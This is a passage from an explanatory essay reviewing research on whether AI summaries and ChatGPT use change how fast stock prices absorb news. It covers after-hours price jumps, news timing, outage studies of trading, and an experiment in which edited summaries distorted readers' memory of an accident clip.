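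The result fits the claim that prices help weaker analysts more. However, almost any useful information would help a forecaster who knows less more than one who knows more, and both improvements are very small. The test also compares two forecasters rather than markets with more and less AI, so it can't show that the spread of AI makes prices reveal fewer new facts, which is the more worrying half of the argument.

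The other test was closer to that half. Shimao gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same anonymous financial data for 50 cases, each covering one company in one quarter. He then changed only a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the estimate than the older model's did. That gap was nearly twice as large as when he left the returns out, as one would expect if the newer model drew more information from the returns.

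In the simple version of the theory, extra public information should make a private clue matter less, but both models responded more to the private estimate when they had the returns. The newer model may also just be more cautious about a number it is given. Nobody in the test traded, so it shows at most how a forecaster treats a clue, not how much of that clue reaches a price.

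## Whether any delay is left for a summary to remove

An AI summary can speed up price discovery only if the price hasn't already absorbed the news when the summary appears. For earnings figures from the largest companies, there is almost no delay left to remove.

### The first few seconds

Most American companies publish their quarterly results outside the stock exchange's normal hours, when trading continues at a lower volume. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) studied 50 American shares between 2008 and 2020, chosen for the heaviest after-hours trading on results days. When Apple published its results on 30 July 2020, the first trades came 15 milliseconds later, and more than 800 took place within a second. This was a single release by one of the world's most traded companies, so the researchers also tested how often prices jump, or move suddenly instead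 of in many small steps.

Their test compares two totals. One is the sum of the squared price changes. The other multiplies the size of each change by the size of a nearby one, adds up the products and scales the result by π/2. Suppose a price changes by 0.1, 0.1, 5 and 0.1. The squares add up to 25.03, but the scaled total from neighbouring changes is only 1.59, because the changes on either side of the jump are small. Without a jump, the totals would be close. Using a version that filters out the noise in after-hours prices, Christensen and colleagues found jumps on 91% of days with results and on fewer than 4% of other days.

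Because a sudden price move can still be too small or too large, the researchers tested a trading rule: buy or sell a company's shares based on how its earnings compared with analysts' forecasts, then close the position by 6:30 the same evening. Between 2008 and 2015, a trader who waited ten seconds and paid the quoted price would still have earned an average of 0.80% per trade. Between 2016 and 2020, a trader who paid the quoted price made no significant profit even without waiting. Prices in the later period had largely settled within five minutes.

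Someone who reads an AI summary of such results is therefore too late to help the price absorb the earnings figure, even if the AI wrote it instantly. But the trading rule used only that figure, so the test doesn't measure how well prices absorbed the rest of the report. The 50 shares are also unusual. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of 1,500 companies in which a fifth of the shares didn't trade after hours on results days, and the typical small company's shares traded seven times. A share that hasn't traded still has its old price, so a summary might help there if it attracts buyers and sellers, as AP's automated articles seem to have done.

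### Articles that follow the price

Many AI summaries condense articles, which often appear after the market has reacted. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Track or Follow?*, collected about 100,000 items that the news service Benzinga published between July 2024 and September 2026 on the 100 most traded companies in the S&P 500. They matched 2,709 earnings items with the companies' filings. About 72% of these items appeared after the filing, and the median delay was 32 minutes.

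The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini rate how 27,556 developments would affect the companies' prospects, on a five-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. They compared these ratings with abnormal returns using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.119 for returns on the day of the event and the day after, but only 0.023 for returns counted from the first trade after publication. Most of the agreement between the AI and the market therefore came from price moves before publication.

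Benzinga's outside contributors reported the price move itself in 19% of their items, while its own news desk did so in fewer than 1%. On items that mentioned the move, the correlation was 0.341. If an article says that shares jumped 8% on strong results, a model can match the market's reaction without understanding the results. Studies that grade AI on whether it matches the day's price move may therefore overrate its understanding, unless they exclude such articles.

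Feng and colleagues chose these timing tests after seeing the data, so the figures need confirmation. GPT-4.1 mini is also a small model from 2025, and a better one might find more in the text. But the pattern was the same with FinBERT, an older model that scores the tone of financial text, where the figure fell from 0.094 to 0.004.

An AI system that reads the filing could deliver the news half an hour before the article. That would help a shareholder in the pump maker who would otherwise wait for the article. It would make the price adjust sooner only if trading programs had not already reacted to the filing.

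### News that takes months to sink in

Over longer periods, prices seem to absorb news much more slowly. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses 6.7 million Reuters articles about American companies from 1996 to 2022. A language model turned each article into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers averaged these lists for each company and month, then removed whatever they could predict from 132 characteristics of the company, such as its size and profitability. For example, articles about a heavily indebted company tend to mention debt, so investors learn little from a mention of it. The researchers called what remained "pure news".

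Each month, they used past data to learn which kinds of pure news had preceded gains or losses, and formed a portfolio that bought some shares and sold others short. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the best of 132 strategies based on known patterns in share prices. It traded only at the end of each month, so these profits did not come from the market's first reaction. The news lost about half its predictive power after one month, but took about 18 months to lose the rest.

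AI models' memory of later events probably doesn't explain this. With a smaller model trained only on text from before each trading date, the Sharpe ratio was still 1.6. Large companies' prices also seemed to adjust about as slowly as small companies' prices once the researchers allowed for the smaller number of large companies. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, by contrast, the drift after headlines was concentrated in small companies.

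The study is less relevant to AI summaries than its title suggests. Its data end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, so AI might have removed the delay since then. The portfolio was also based on years of the market's past mistakes, an advantage no ordinary reader has. An investor could fully understand an article and still not know that the market usually underreacts to such news. Co-author Bryan Kelly also works for the investment firm AQR, which says it may or may not use similar techniques.

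Didisheim and colleagues sorted news into 5,000 topics and checked whether the first price move tended to continue the next month, a sign of underreaction, or reverse, a sign of overreaction. It continued for 61% of topics. Underreaction was more common for topics with many negative words, such as food recalls, or many numbers, such as companies' earnings forecasts. Overreaction was more common for topics with vague language and for heavily covered topics, such as bank bailouts. Together, these four traits explained only about 4% of the differences between topics, so they are poor guides to any one story.

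If investors are slow to absorb figures, a summary could shorten the delay by explaining what the figures mean, or lengthen it by leaving them out. If investors overreact to vague statements, a summary that drops a company's "may" and "could" might make the overreaction worse.

Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) argue in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* that prices adjust slowly because information is scattered across many documents. They treated 12 versions of OpenAI's models, from 2021 to 2025, as summaries of the public text available when each model's training data ended. They used each version to score the outlook for about 7,000 American shares relative to others in the same sector. Shares with better scores had higher returns over the following month, and the link broadly grew stronger over longer periods.

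The link was also stronger for companies that many analysts follow, the opposite of what one would expect if prices were slow because nobody was paying attention. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that the obstacle is the difficulty of combining separate pieces of information. If so, a three-bullet summary of one article would do little to speed up prices, while a chatbot that draws on dozens of documents might do more. However, 12 versions provide only 12 points in time. The end date of a model's main training data is also a weaker safeguard against memorization than its release date, because developers may add newer text in later stages of training.

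### Quick on headlines, slow on meaning

These findings are compatible because reacting to a headline is much easier than working out everything it implies. Comparing earnings with a forecast takes one subtraction, and a program can sell the pump maker's shares as soon as it detects that the company's largest customer is leaving. But to work out whether the company can still meet the conditions on its loans, someone has to read the loan agreement, the last annual report and perhaps the filings of the customer's new supplier.

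Suppose the share falls from 100 to 92 within minutes, then slips to 90 over the next 18 months. The slower decline averages little more than half a basis point per trading day. Feng and colleagues' test would have almost no chance of detecting it, because the test stops at the end of the next trading day and an ordinary share often moves by 1% or more in a day for unrelated reasons. Christensen and colleagues' test stops even earlier, at 6:30 the same evening. They point out that researchers still disagree about whether the drift that used to follow earnings announcements has mostly disappeared.

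Prices may also adjust slowly even when investors already understand the news. Researchers writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) found that sophisticated institutional investors trade slowly on news to avoid revealing their plans. Once the researchers controlled for this, they found that the market overreacted to news. A fund that wants to sell a million of the pump maker's shares may spread the sales over two weeks, even though its managers understood the filing at five past seven, and a summary would not remove that delay. Deliberately slow selling could explain drift over days or weeks, but probably not over 18 months.

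### Reversals that appear without news

One of the largest recent collections of financial news also seems to show overreaction, at least at first. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) used AI to label 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 American shares from 2023 to 2026, and grouped them into 1.68 million events. On average, a share's abnormal returns added up to 0.58% in the direction of the news from five days before publication to the close of publication day. Only 0.20% remained twenty trading days later, so it looks as if the price move was exaggerated and almost two-thirds of it was reversed.

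To check this, the researchers used about 364,000 events with neutral news as a placebo. Neutral news should not push share prices up or down, yet small companies' shares fell 0.92% relative to the benchmark in the month after it. Shares with no recent news also fell relative to the benchmark. The benchmark adjusts only for how strongly a share moves with the market, and it was evidently too high for most shares in those years.

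This error made the market look as if it overreacted to good news and underreacted to bad news. Between the sixth and twentieth trading days after publication, shares fell by an average of 0.62% after good news and 0.63% after bad news. To correct for this, Kargarzadeh and colleagues calculated

adjusted move = s × (AR − b)

where AR is the abnormal return, b is the average abnormal return after neutral news for companies of similar size, and s is 1 for good news and −1 for bad. After the correction, the average move was close to zero for both good and bad news. Some kinds of news still stood out:

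| Kind of news | Adjusted move, days 6 to 20 | Evidence after allowing for tests of 17 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and share buybacks | +0.35% | Strong |
| Earnings results | +0.22% | Strong |
| Companies' own forecasts | +0.13% | Weak |
| Analysts' actions | +0.10% | Borderline |
| Product launches | −0.18% | Borderline |
| Changes in leadership | −0.18% | Borderline |
| News about the wider economy | −0.34% | Strong |

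A plus sign means the price kept moving in the direction of the news, and a minus sign means it moved back. The figure for product launches is especially doubtful because it changes sign when the researchers compare launches only with neutral news about launches.

Most of the reversal was therefore a measurement error, and it doesn't contradict the drift that others have found. Lopez-Lira and Tang, like Didisheim and colleagues, used portfolios that bought some shares and sold others short, so a fall common to all shares mostly cancels out. Kargarzadeh and colleagues agree with Didisheim and colleagues that prices underreact to news full of numbers. They disagree about bad news. Prices drift after it in Didisheim and colleagues' data, but not in Kargarzadeh and colleagues' data once they subtract the placebo.

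By the close of the day earnings news was published, prices had already moved 1.41% in the direction of the news, and they later drifted only 0.22%. Some of the early movement may reflect articles that described a price move after it happened. Counting only the first report of each story reduced the 1.41% to 1.02%. Prices moved 0.36% on the day of a rumour but only 0.01% on the day of the next firmer report of the same kind about the same company, so a summary of that firmer report would have added little.

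The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Two of them work for Zanista AI, which sells the news data they used, and others work for TailState Intelligence and Increase Alpha. A company that sells news data would presumably like to show that news predicts returns, but the main finding goes against that interest. Betting against the direction of small companies' news about launches and partnerships earned 15.8% a year before costs, while shorting every small company in the news earned 15.9%.

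### Old news that looks new

A summary can also make the market less efficient by repeating what investors already know. In Kargarzadeh and colleagues' collection, 55% of the articles followed up on a story already running. Fedyk and Hodson note that the Bloomberg Terminal carries more than a million articles a day, most of them with few or no new facts. Some reprint one old story, while others combine several. Feng and colleagues cite research in which prices reacted to old news when an article combined earlier stories, as AI summaries of several articles do.

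Tetlock found that part of the price move on stale news tends to reverse within a week. Birz (2012), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, found a similar pattern for the American market as a whole. Newspaper stories about already public unemployment figures were linked to the following week's returns on the S&P 500, and the effect then reversed completely.

Repeating old news can move a price toward the share's value or past it. If the pump maker's share is worth 90 but still trades at 96 on Thursday, a summary of Tuesday's filing that prompts more selling moves the price the right way. The same summary pushes the price too low if it has already reached 90. The reversals Tetlock found suggest that repeated news more often pushes prices too far, at least for the companies and years he studied. An AI system can't distinguish the two cases without information on how much of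 the news the price already reflects.

In September 2008, according to the NPR reporter David Schaper, someone at a financial research firm searched Google for new bankruptcy filings. The first result was a 2002 story on a Florida newspaper's website about the bankruptcy of United Airlines, and it soon went out by mistake on Bloomberg's news service. The firm insisted that the page had carried that day's date, while the newspaper's owner said the content was clearly about events in 2002.

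In *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed what followed. The share price of United's parent company fell by as much as 76% within minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. It rebounded once the mistake was clear, but closed down 11.2%. Three trading sessions later, it was still below the range their model gave as plausible without the false story. On the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they reported that the shares of four other airlines had fallen by 26% to 32% at their lowest point that day and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%.

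This is a single case from a financial crisis, and the estimate of lasting damage depends on the model. The false story may also have reminded investors that airlines could go bankrupt. But the case shows that a quick correction may not fully undo the effect of old news.

An AI system could make the same mistake, much as chatbots have presented other outdated facts as current. It could also prevent the mistake, because a system that read the whole article might have noticed that the events were from 2002. The danger is greatest for someone who sees only the summary, because a line saying that United's parent had filed for bankruptcy would leave out the names, figures and events that could have shown a careful reader how old the story was.

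### Evidence that would settle the question

To show that summaries remove a delay, researchers would need to record when each filing, article and summary appeared, and measure returns from each time. Otherwise they may credit the summary with price moves that came before it. They would also need a comparison with neutral news, as in Kargarzadeh and colleagues' study, so that they don't mistake the effect of a poor benchmark for drift or reversal.

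Repeating Didisheim and colleagues' test on data from 2023 onwards would help show whether AI has shortened the delay. If AI has made news much easier to understand, pure news should now predict returns for only weeks instead of 18 months. The delay should shrink most for text full of numbers and for information scattered across many documents. If the delay is as long as before, difficulty in reading and combining the news was probably not its main cause.

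A Sharpe ratio of 3.1 estimated from four years of monthly returns would have a standard error of about 0.6, which is precise enough to detect a fall by half but not by a fifth. Even a large fall wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since after-hours prices came to adjust faster between 2008 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

A news service could run a better test by adding AI summaries to articles about randomly chosen companies for a year or two, then comparing how long prices drifted with and without them. Unexpected outages of AI services are a rougher version of this experiment. Because they usually last only hours, they can show how AI affects immediate trading but not whether it shortens an 18-month drift.

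## What happens to trading when AI tools go offline

People ask AI about a company most when something has just happened to it. Trading is heavy at such times anyway, so a link between AI use and trading is weak evidence that one causes the other. An unexpected outage is closer to an experiment because it takes the tool away from everyone at once, usually for reasons unrelated to share prices. Researchers can measure how trading changes during the outage and test whether a known pattern weakens, as Cheng, Hu and Li did with the effect of disagreement between AI models.

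### What an outage can measure

Xiaoxue He (2026) looked up the causes of 21 ChatGPT outages for *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*. OpenAI had explained 11 of them, citing causes that included software bugs, an unstable database and a power failure at a data centre. But outages can also be related to the market. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) collected 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services. Among disruptions of AI models with a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud provider, whose failure could also slow brokers' apps. Another 19% came from too much demand, which might itself follow big news. About 95% of the AI companies' reports gave no cause.

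An outage shows what happens when people suddenly lose a tool they rely on. They lose summaries along with everything else they use ChatGPT for, and the stock market studies have no record of what users had been asking. Some users switch to another chatbot, which makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is. People also keep what they have already learned. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for months and kept up their faster pace when it went offline.

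Existing trading software also keeps working when AI tools go offline. Wu studied automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that shows both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new programs fell by a third, but existing programs that profit from price differences traded as usual. AI had evidently helped to write the software, but the trades alone would not have shown this. Studies of share trading during outages can't detect this kind of contribution either.

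### Less trading, especially after news

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), one of the first outage studies, covers eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell during them. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the drop. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports roughly 6%.

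Trading volume did not fall noticeably until about 30 minutes into an outage. A program that needed ChatGPT to place its orders would have stopped immediately, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to decide what to trade. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to interpret that news. It was also larger for companies with more short-term institutional owners, and Chong reports that institutions cut their trading more than retail investors did.

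Cheng, Lin and Zhao also looked at price impact, which is how far a price moves in the direction of a trade. Anyone selling the pump maker's shares might know something bad about the company, so other traders lower the price they will pay. They have less reason to do so if fewer sellers are well informed. Price impact and the variance of returns both fell during the outages, and the researchers concluded that some informed trading had stopped. Their 2024 working paper also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

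The working paper then used the fall in a company's trading volume during outages to measure how much AI-assisted trading its shares normally attract. The share prices of companies with more AI-assisted trading were more informative in the long run, meaning they better reflected the companies' fundamentals. This is the study's most important evidence that AI helps markets, but also its most fragile. Eight outages give only a rough estimate for any one company, and the companies that attract AI users may differ from others in ways that also make their prices more informative. The last outage came only nine months after ChatGPT's public release, so the measure describes early users.

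Research on professional investors reached similar conclusions. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund gained nothing. An earlier version of the paper used ChatGPT outages to support the claim that AI caused the higher returns. The hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient, though at first it also widened the gap between better- and worse-informed traders.

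### Calmer markets without ChatGPT

Xiaoxue He's study is more critical of AI. It covers 21 complete outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours for between 16 minutes and a full trading day. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval, for the same share, on the five preceding trading days. Retail trades are recognisable in the exchange data because brokers usually execute them off the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price. The data exclude shares that retail investors rarely trade and contain 1.56 million intervals for 2,340 shares.

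| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | −2.5% |
| Gap that traders actually paid | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9% |
| Company-specific volatility | −12.1% |
| Industry-wide volatility | −20.6% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern accounted for 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns within an industry, down from 20.8% in normal times. Across the whole market, the figure fell from 17.0% to 11.4%.

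Xiaoxue He calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer". In this account, retail investors who consult it make similar trades in many shares at once, so their mistakes don't cancel out. When ChatGPT goes offline, they return to buying shares that have fallen overnight and selling shares that have risen. This helps the market by providing buyers when others want to sell. By the study's estimates, this pattern was almost six times as strong during outages, although investors' response to earlier days' returns didn't change.

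The evidence that retail investors disagreed more during outages is weaker than it looks, because all three measures of disagreement use trading volume. Two of them subtract market-wide trading from a share's retail trading, after adjusting for the number of shares. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that institutions cut their trading more than retail investors did, so the difference can rise even if nobody's opinion has changed.

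More direct measures of retail trading show a smaller effect. Across the market, the strongest common pattern in retail buying and selling accounted for 3.2% of the variation normally and 3.0% during outages, not a detectable change. Within industries, its share fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. Retail trading was not noticeably less one-sided during outages, and fluctuations in the balance between buying and selling increased by less than 2%.

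It is also hard to see how losing about one retail trade in sixteen could reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter. The data cover a huge number of intervals, but the market has only one level of volatility at a time, so this result depends on 21 outages and about a hundred comparison periods. One outage, on 20 March 2023, lasted from 12:41 until after the market closed, and its comparison days came from the week before, just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The market may well have been calmer on 20 March for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

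As a check, the study repeats the tests as if each outage had happened a day earlier. These false outages had no statistically significant effect on volatility or on the gap traders paid, which supports the main findings. But retail volume was 2.4% lower and the number of retail trades 3.6% lower. Although those declines could be chance, they are about half as large as the declines during the real outages, so something other than ChatGPT may explain part of the fall in retail trading.

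### Testing for overreaction with reversals

To find out whether these similar trades were an overreaction, Xiaoxue He tested whether prices later moved back. The test starts from the balance of retail trades in each five-minute interval:

imbalance = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

With 30 buys and 70 sells, the imbalance is −0.4. The study then estimates how well this number predicts later returns. Leaving out the terms for buying and other influences, the equation is

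later return = b × S + c × (S × O)

S is the imbalance when there are more sells than buys, and zero otherwise. O is 1 during an outage and 0 at other times. Because S is negative, a positive b means the price kept falling after heavy selling, and a negative b means it rose. The coefficient c is the difference an outage makes.

If retail sellers know something, b should stay positive. If they overreact, b should start positive and turn negative. If ChatGPT causes the overreaction, c should have the opposite sign to b throughout.

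| Return over the next | Normal times (b) | Significance level | Change during outages (c) | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.009 | 1% | −0.013 | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 0.012 | 1% | −0.022 | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 0.010 | 5% | −0.030 | 10% |
| 25 minutes | 0.007 | Not significant | −0.041 | 10% |
| 1 day | −0.092 | Not significant | 0.544 | 10% |
| 3 days | −0.196 | 5% | 0.484 | 10% |
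| 5 days | −0.191 | 5% | 0.290 | Not significant |

The estimates all have the predicted signs. But a result at the 10% level would turn up about one time in ten even if outages made no difference. Researchers usually require 5% or better, and none of the outage estimates for selling meets that standard. The seven estimates also overlap, since the three-day return includes the one-day return, so they aren't seven separate pieces of evidence.

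The sizes of the estimates are also odd. The three-day recovery is about 16 times as large as the fall in the first ten minutes, so it can't just be that fall reversing. Some of the original fall may have happened in the same five minutes as the selling, which the test leaves out. The pattern also changes direction during outages, whereas the paper suggests that it only fades. Adding the two three-day figures gives −0.196 + 0.484 = 0.288, which means prices kept falling after heavy selling. Taken literally, retail investors were better at choosing what to sell without ChatGPT. In the check with false outages, the five-day estimate was 0.507, larger than the estimate for real outages and significant at the 10% level.

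In normal times, prices rose after heavy retail buying, and the rise did not reverse within five days. According to the paper, outages made no significant difference to this, but its table includes a three-day estimate of −0.545, significant at the 1% level. This is the strongest outage estimate in the test, and it supports the opposite conclusion, since retail buying predicted gains when ChatGPT was available and losses when it wasn't. Only one of the seven periods shows a significant effect, so it may be a fluke. But the results for selling are weaker, and a reader who accepts those can't easily dismiss this one.

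Two follow-up tests give the overreaction account better support. One splits selling into a part that continues earlier selling, a part that responds to recent returns, and a remainder that should contain any overreaction. The three-day outage estimate for the remainder is 0.670, significant at the 1% level. The other test finds that outages matter less for companies with many recent announcements. Xiaoxue He suggests that ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more information to draw on. Both tests cover only selling because, according to the paper, retail investors generally sell only shares they already own, so selling involves more deliberate thought, whereas they often buy whatever catches their attention.

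### Gains that may have peaked

A third study, Wang's *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, predicts that price accuracy first rises and then falls as AI adoption grows, because AI puts more information into trades but also makes traders' errors more alike.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the gain in information is proportional to the share of traders who use AI, a. If only AI users share errors, the shared part of the average error's variance is

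a²ρσ²

with ρ and σ² as in Ross and colleagues' formula. If adoption goes from 10% to 20% of traders, the gain doubles but the shared error quadruples. At some point an additional user does more harm than good. This is only an illustration of the mechanism, not Wang's own model.

Wang has published an abstract and sends the draft on request. The main measure is the variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short periods:

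variance ratio = variance of returns over q periods / (q × variance of returns over one period)

The ratio is 1 if price moves are unrelated to one another, above 1 if they tend to continue, and below 1 if they tend to reverse. It rose during ChatGPT outages, which Wang interprets as a sign that price discovery slowed.

That interpretation depends on where the ratio started. Suppose the variance of half-hour returns is 6, and temporary swings raise the variance of five-minute returns from 1 to 1.2. The ratio is then 6 / (6 × 1.2) = 0.83. If an outage removes those swings, the ratio rises to 1, even though prices have become more accurate. The abstract gives the direction of the change but not the starting level, so the result could also fit Xiaoxue He's account.

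Wang also used outages to estimate how much each company's shares depend on ChatGPT. More dependent companies had larger gains in price efficiency, but these gains peaked in mid-October 2023, about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. Increasingly similar errors could explain the decline, but so could the growth of rival chatbots, which would make dependence on ChatGPT a less accurate measure of total AI use. According to Lee, Cheng doubts that the benefits his team found will last once everyone uses ChatGPT to trade.

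Cheng, Lin and Zhao's favourable results can't differ from Xiaoxue He's merely because one study looked at a later stage of adoption. All eight of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's outages came before the peak, which fits their results, but so did 14 of Xiaoxue He's 21 outages, which made up three-quarters of that study's total outage time.

Lu, Xu and Vulicevic's *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (March 2026) examines the reaction to news more directly. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes the study's design publicly but reserves the findings for subscribers. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic took company news from the Dow Jones newswire between March 2023 and November 2025 and looked for outages of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that coincided with the news and lasted past the market's close. They measured daily abnormal returns against similar shares. If AI helps prices absorb news, shares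 should react less on the day of news that arrives during an outage, and drift more afterwards. If AI causes overreaction, the first move should also be smaller, but less of it should reverse. The design treats outages at several providers, which leave users with fewer alternatives, as a separate category.

### Lost information or less noise

Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trades moved prices less and prices fluctuated less while ChatGPT was offline, as did Xiaoxue He. Cheng, Lin and Zhao concluded that the market had lost information, while Xiaoxue He concluded that it had lost noise. If a sale of the pump maker's shares normally lowers the price by 20 cents within five minutes, but by only 17 cents during an outage, other traders may have reacted less because the seller was less likely to be informed. Fewer people may also have been selling on the same chatbot's advice in those five minutes.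 Short-term figures for price impact and volatility can't distinguish between these explanations.

The studies may also describe different groups of investors. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found the larger drop in trading among institutions, while Xiaoxue He looked at retail trades in shares popular with retail investors. But the price impact and volatility in both studies come from everyone's trades, so some of the calm that Xiaoxue He attributes to retail investors may have come from institutions trading less at the same time.

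Later returns are the clearest way to tell whether the missing 3 cents were information or noise. In normal times, the price should still be lower weeks after the sale if they were information, and should have recovered if they were noise. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's result on long-run informativeness supports the information explanation, while the reversal test supports noise for selling but not for buying. Neither is strong enough to settle the question. A better test would pool all the outages since 2023 and follow prices for several weeks after comparable trades, with a commitment in advance to specific periods and to testing both buying and selling.

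Both readings could be right at different times. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that outages reduced trading most when a company had fresh news, and Xiaoxue He found that the signs of overreaction were weakest for companies with many recent announcements. ChatGPT may help prices adjust when investors ask it to summarize a new filing, such as the pump maker's, but add noise when they ask a month later, with no fresh news, whether to sell. No outage study has tested this directly.

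Records of individual accounts would show whether the people who stopped trading had been making similar trades. The closest evidence comes from Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. According to Xiaoxue He, a study of trading accounts found that correlations across investors' holdings and the volatility of their portfolios both rose during the ban. This suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people diversify. It may also count against the claim that ChatGPT makes investors behave alike, although the shares in one person's portfolio can become more correlated without different people's portfolios becoming more similar.

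The Italian ban raised trading costs. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, especially for companies with few analysts or institutional investors. The gap narrowed during outages in the United States, perhaps because they were shorter. When ChatGPT is down for an hour, dealers face fewer well-informed traders, but the public knows about as much as before. Over several weeks, less research gets done, and during the ban Italian analysts did publish fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. If that is the reason, short outages make AI look more harmful to trading conditions than it is.

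People's prompts would show what they were asking and whether they got the same answers. According to WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), retail trades began to follow AI's assessments of companies almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped following them during outages. This is good evidence that people acted on what the AI told them, but not that the AI was right. Xiaoxue He cites research on queries sent to a large AI provider, which linked AI use to better-informed trading and worse liquidity. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's interpretation predicts both, though the link doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

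A broker with its own chatbot could settle much of this because it has records of both its customers' questions and their trades. During a chatbot outage, it could identify the customers who normally consult the chatbot after news, see which trades they stopped making, and check a month later whether those trades would have been good.

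## Whether readers come to believe what the summary says

Trading records can show that people acted on what an AI told them, but not what they believed. A summary, accurate or not, matters for prices or elections only if readers absorb what it says. Experiments on readers test this more directly, though they don't all measure the same thing.

A person who reads a summary about the pump maker may learn something true, such as that the company has lost its largest customer. She may come to believe something false, such as that the second factory is closing. Or she may come to agree more with the summary's slant or with other people who read it. These outcomes can occur separately, so a whole town could come to agree that the minister broke his promise without anyone learning what the contract was worth.

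### The wrong road sign

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that people absorb errors. The researchers first checked how well AI describes a simple event. In two 25-second animated clips, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up again. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described each clip five times. They were told to write at least 300 words, stay neutral and invent nothing.

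*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that all 20 of the model's video descriptions contained errors, between 7 and 21 each. On average they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The model also added details to 60% of them, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. We can learn little about news summaries from these counts, because most news summaries condense text, and a model that misses a collision in a video may still correctly summarize an article about one.

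In the more relevant experiment, on people, American adults watched one of the clips and read a summary of it one to two days later. ChatGPT drafted the summary, and the researchers edited it so that the road sign either matched the clip or didn't. They told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip. The main analysis covers 328 people. The figures for the two labels come from a Russian account of the study, Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026).

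| What participants read | Correct about the road sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 83.6% |
| Misleading summary | 44.8% |
| Misleading summary, supposedly by AI | 46.3% |
| Misleading summary, supposedly by a person | 43.4% |

A simple model gives a sense of how many people followed the summary. Suppose that a share m of participants answered from their own memory, a share f followed the summary, and a share g guessed and were right half the time. If the shares were the same whichever version people read, then

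m + f + g/2 = 0.836 (accurate summary)

m + g/2 = 0.448 (misleading summary)

Subtracting one from the other gives f = 0.388. Since the shares add up to 1, m is 0.284 and g is 0.328. So about 39% followed the summary, 28% relied on what they had seen, and 33% guessed.

Some of the 39% may have forgotten the sign, while others may never have noticed it and simply accepted what they read. Either way, their answer contradicted the clip they had watched. Participants got 91.4% of the other 11 questions right on average, so they had not forgotten the clip as a whole.

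Telling people that AI wrote the text made no detectable difference. The gap between the two labels was 2.9 percentage points, but assuming equal groups of about 80 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points worse to 18 points better. A label might therefore help somewhat, though even an 18-point gain would leave readers of the misleading summary far less accurate than readers of the accurate one. The researchers also did not find that the effect depended on how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

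### From a filmed accident to the news

Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns found this effect in 1978 in much the same experiment, using slides of a car accident, a stop sign and a yield sign. Misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it immediately after the event. Sim and colleagues presented the summary just before the test, so their result may be close to the largest effect one could expect. Their result doesn't show how many people would still have the sign wrong a month later.

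The closest parallel among news readers is someone who reads Tuesday's article about the pump maker and asks a chatbot a follow-up question on Thursday, as many chatbot users do. Someone who reads only the summary can't check it against a remembered article, and may accept an error even more readily.

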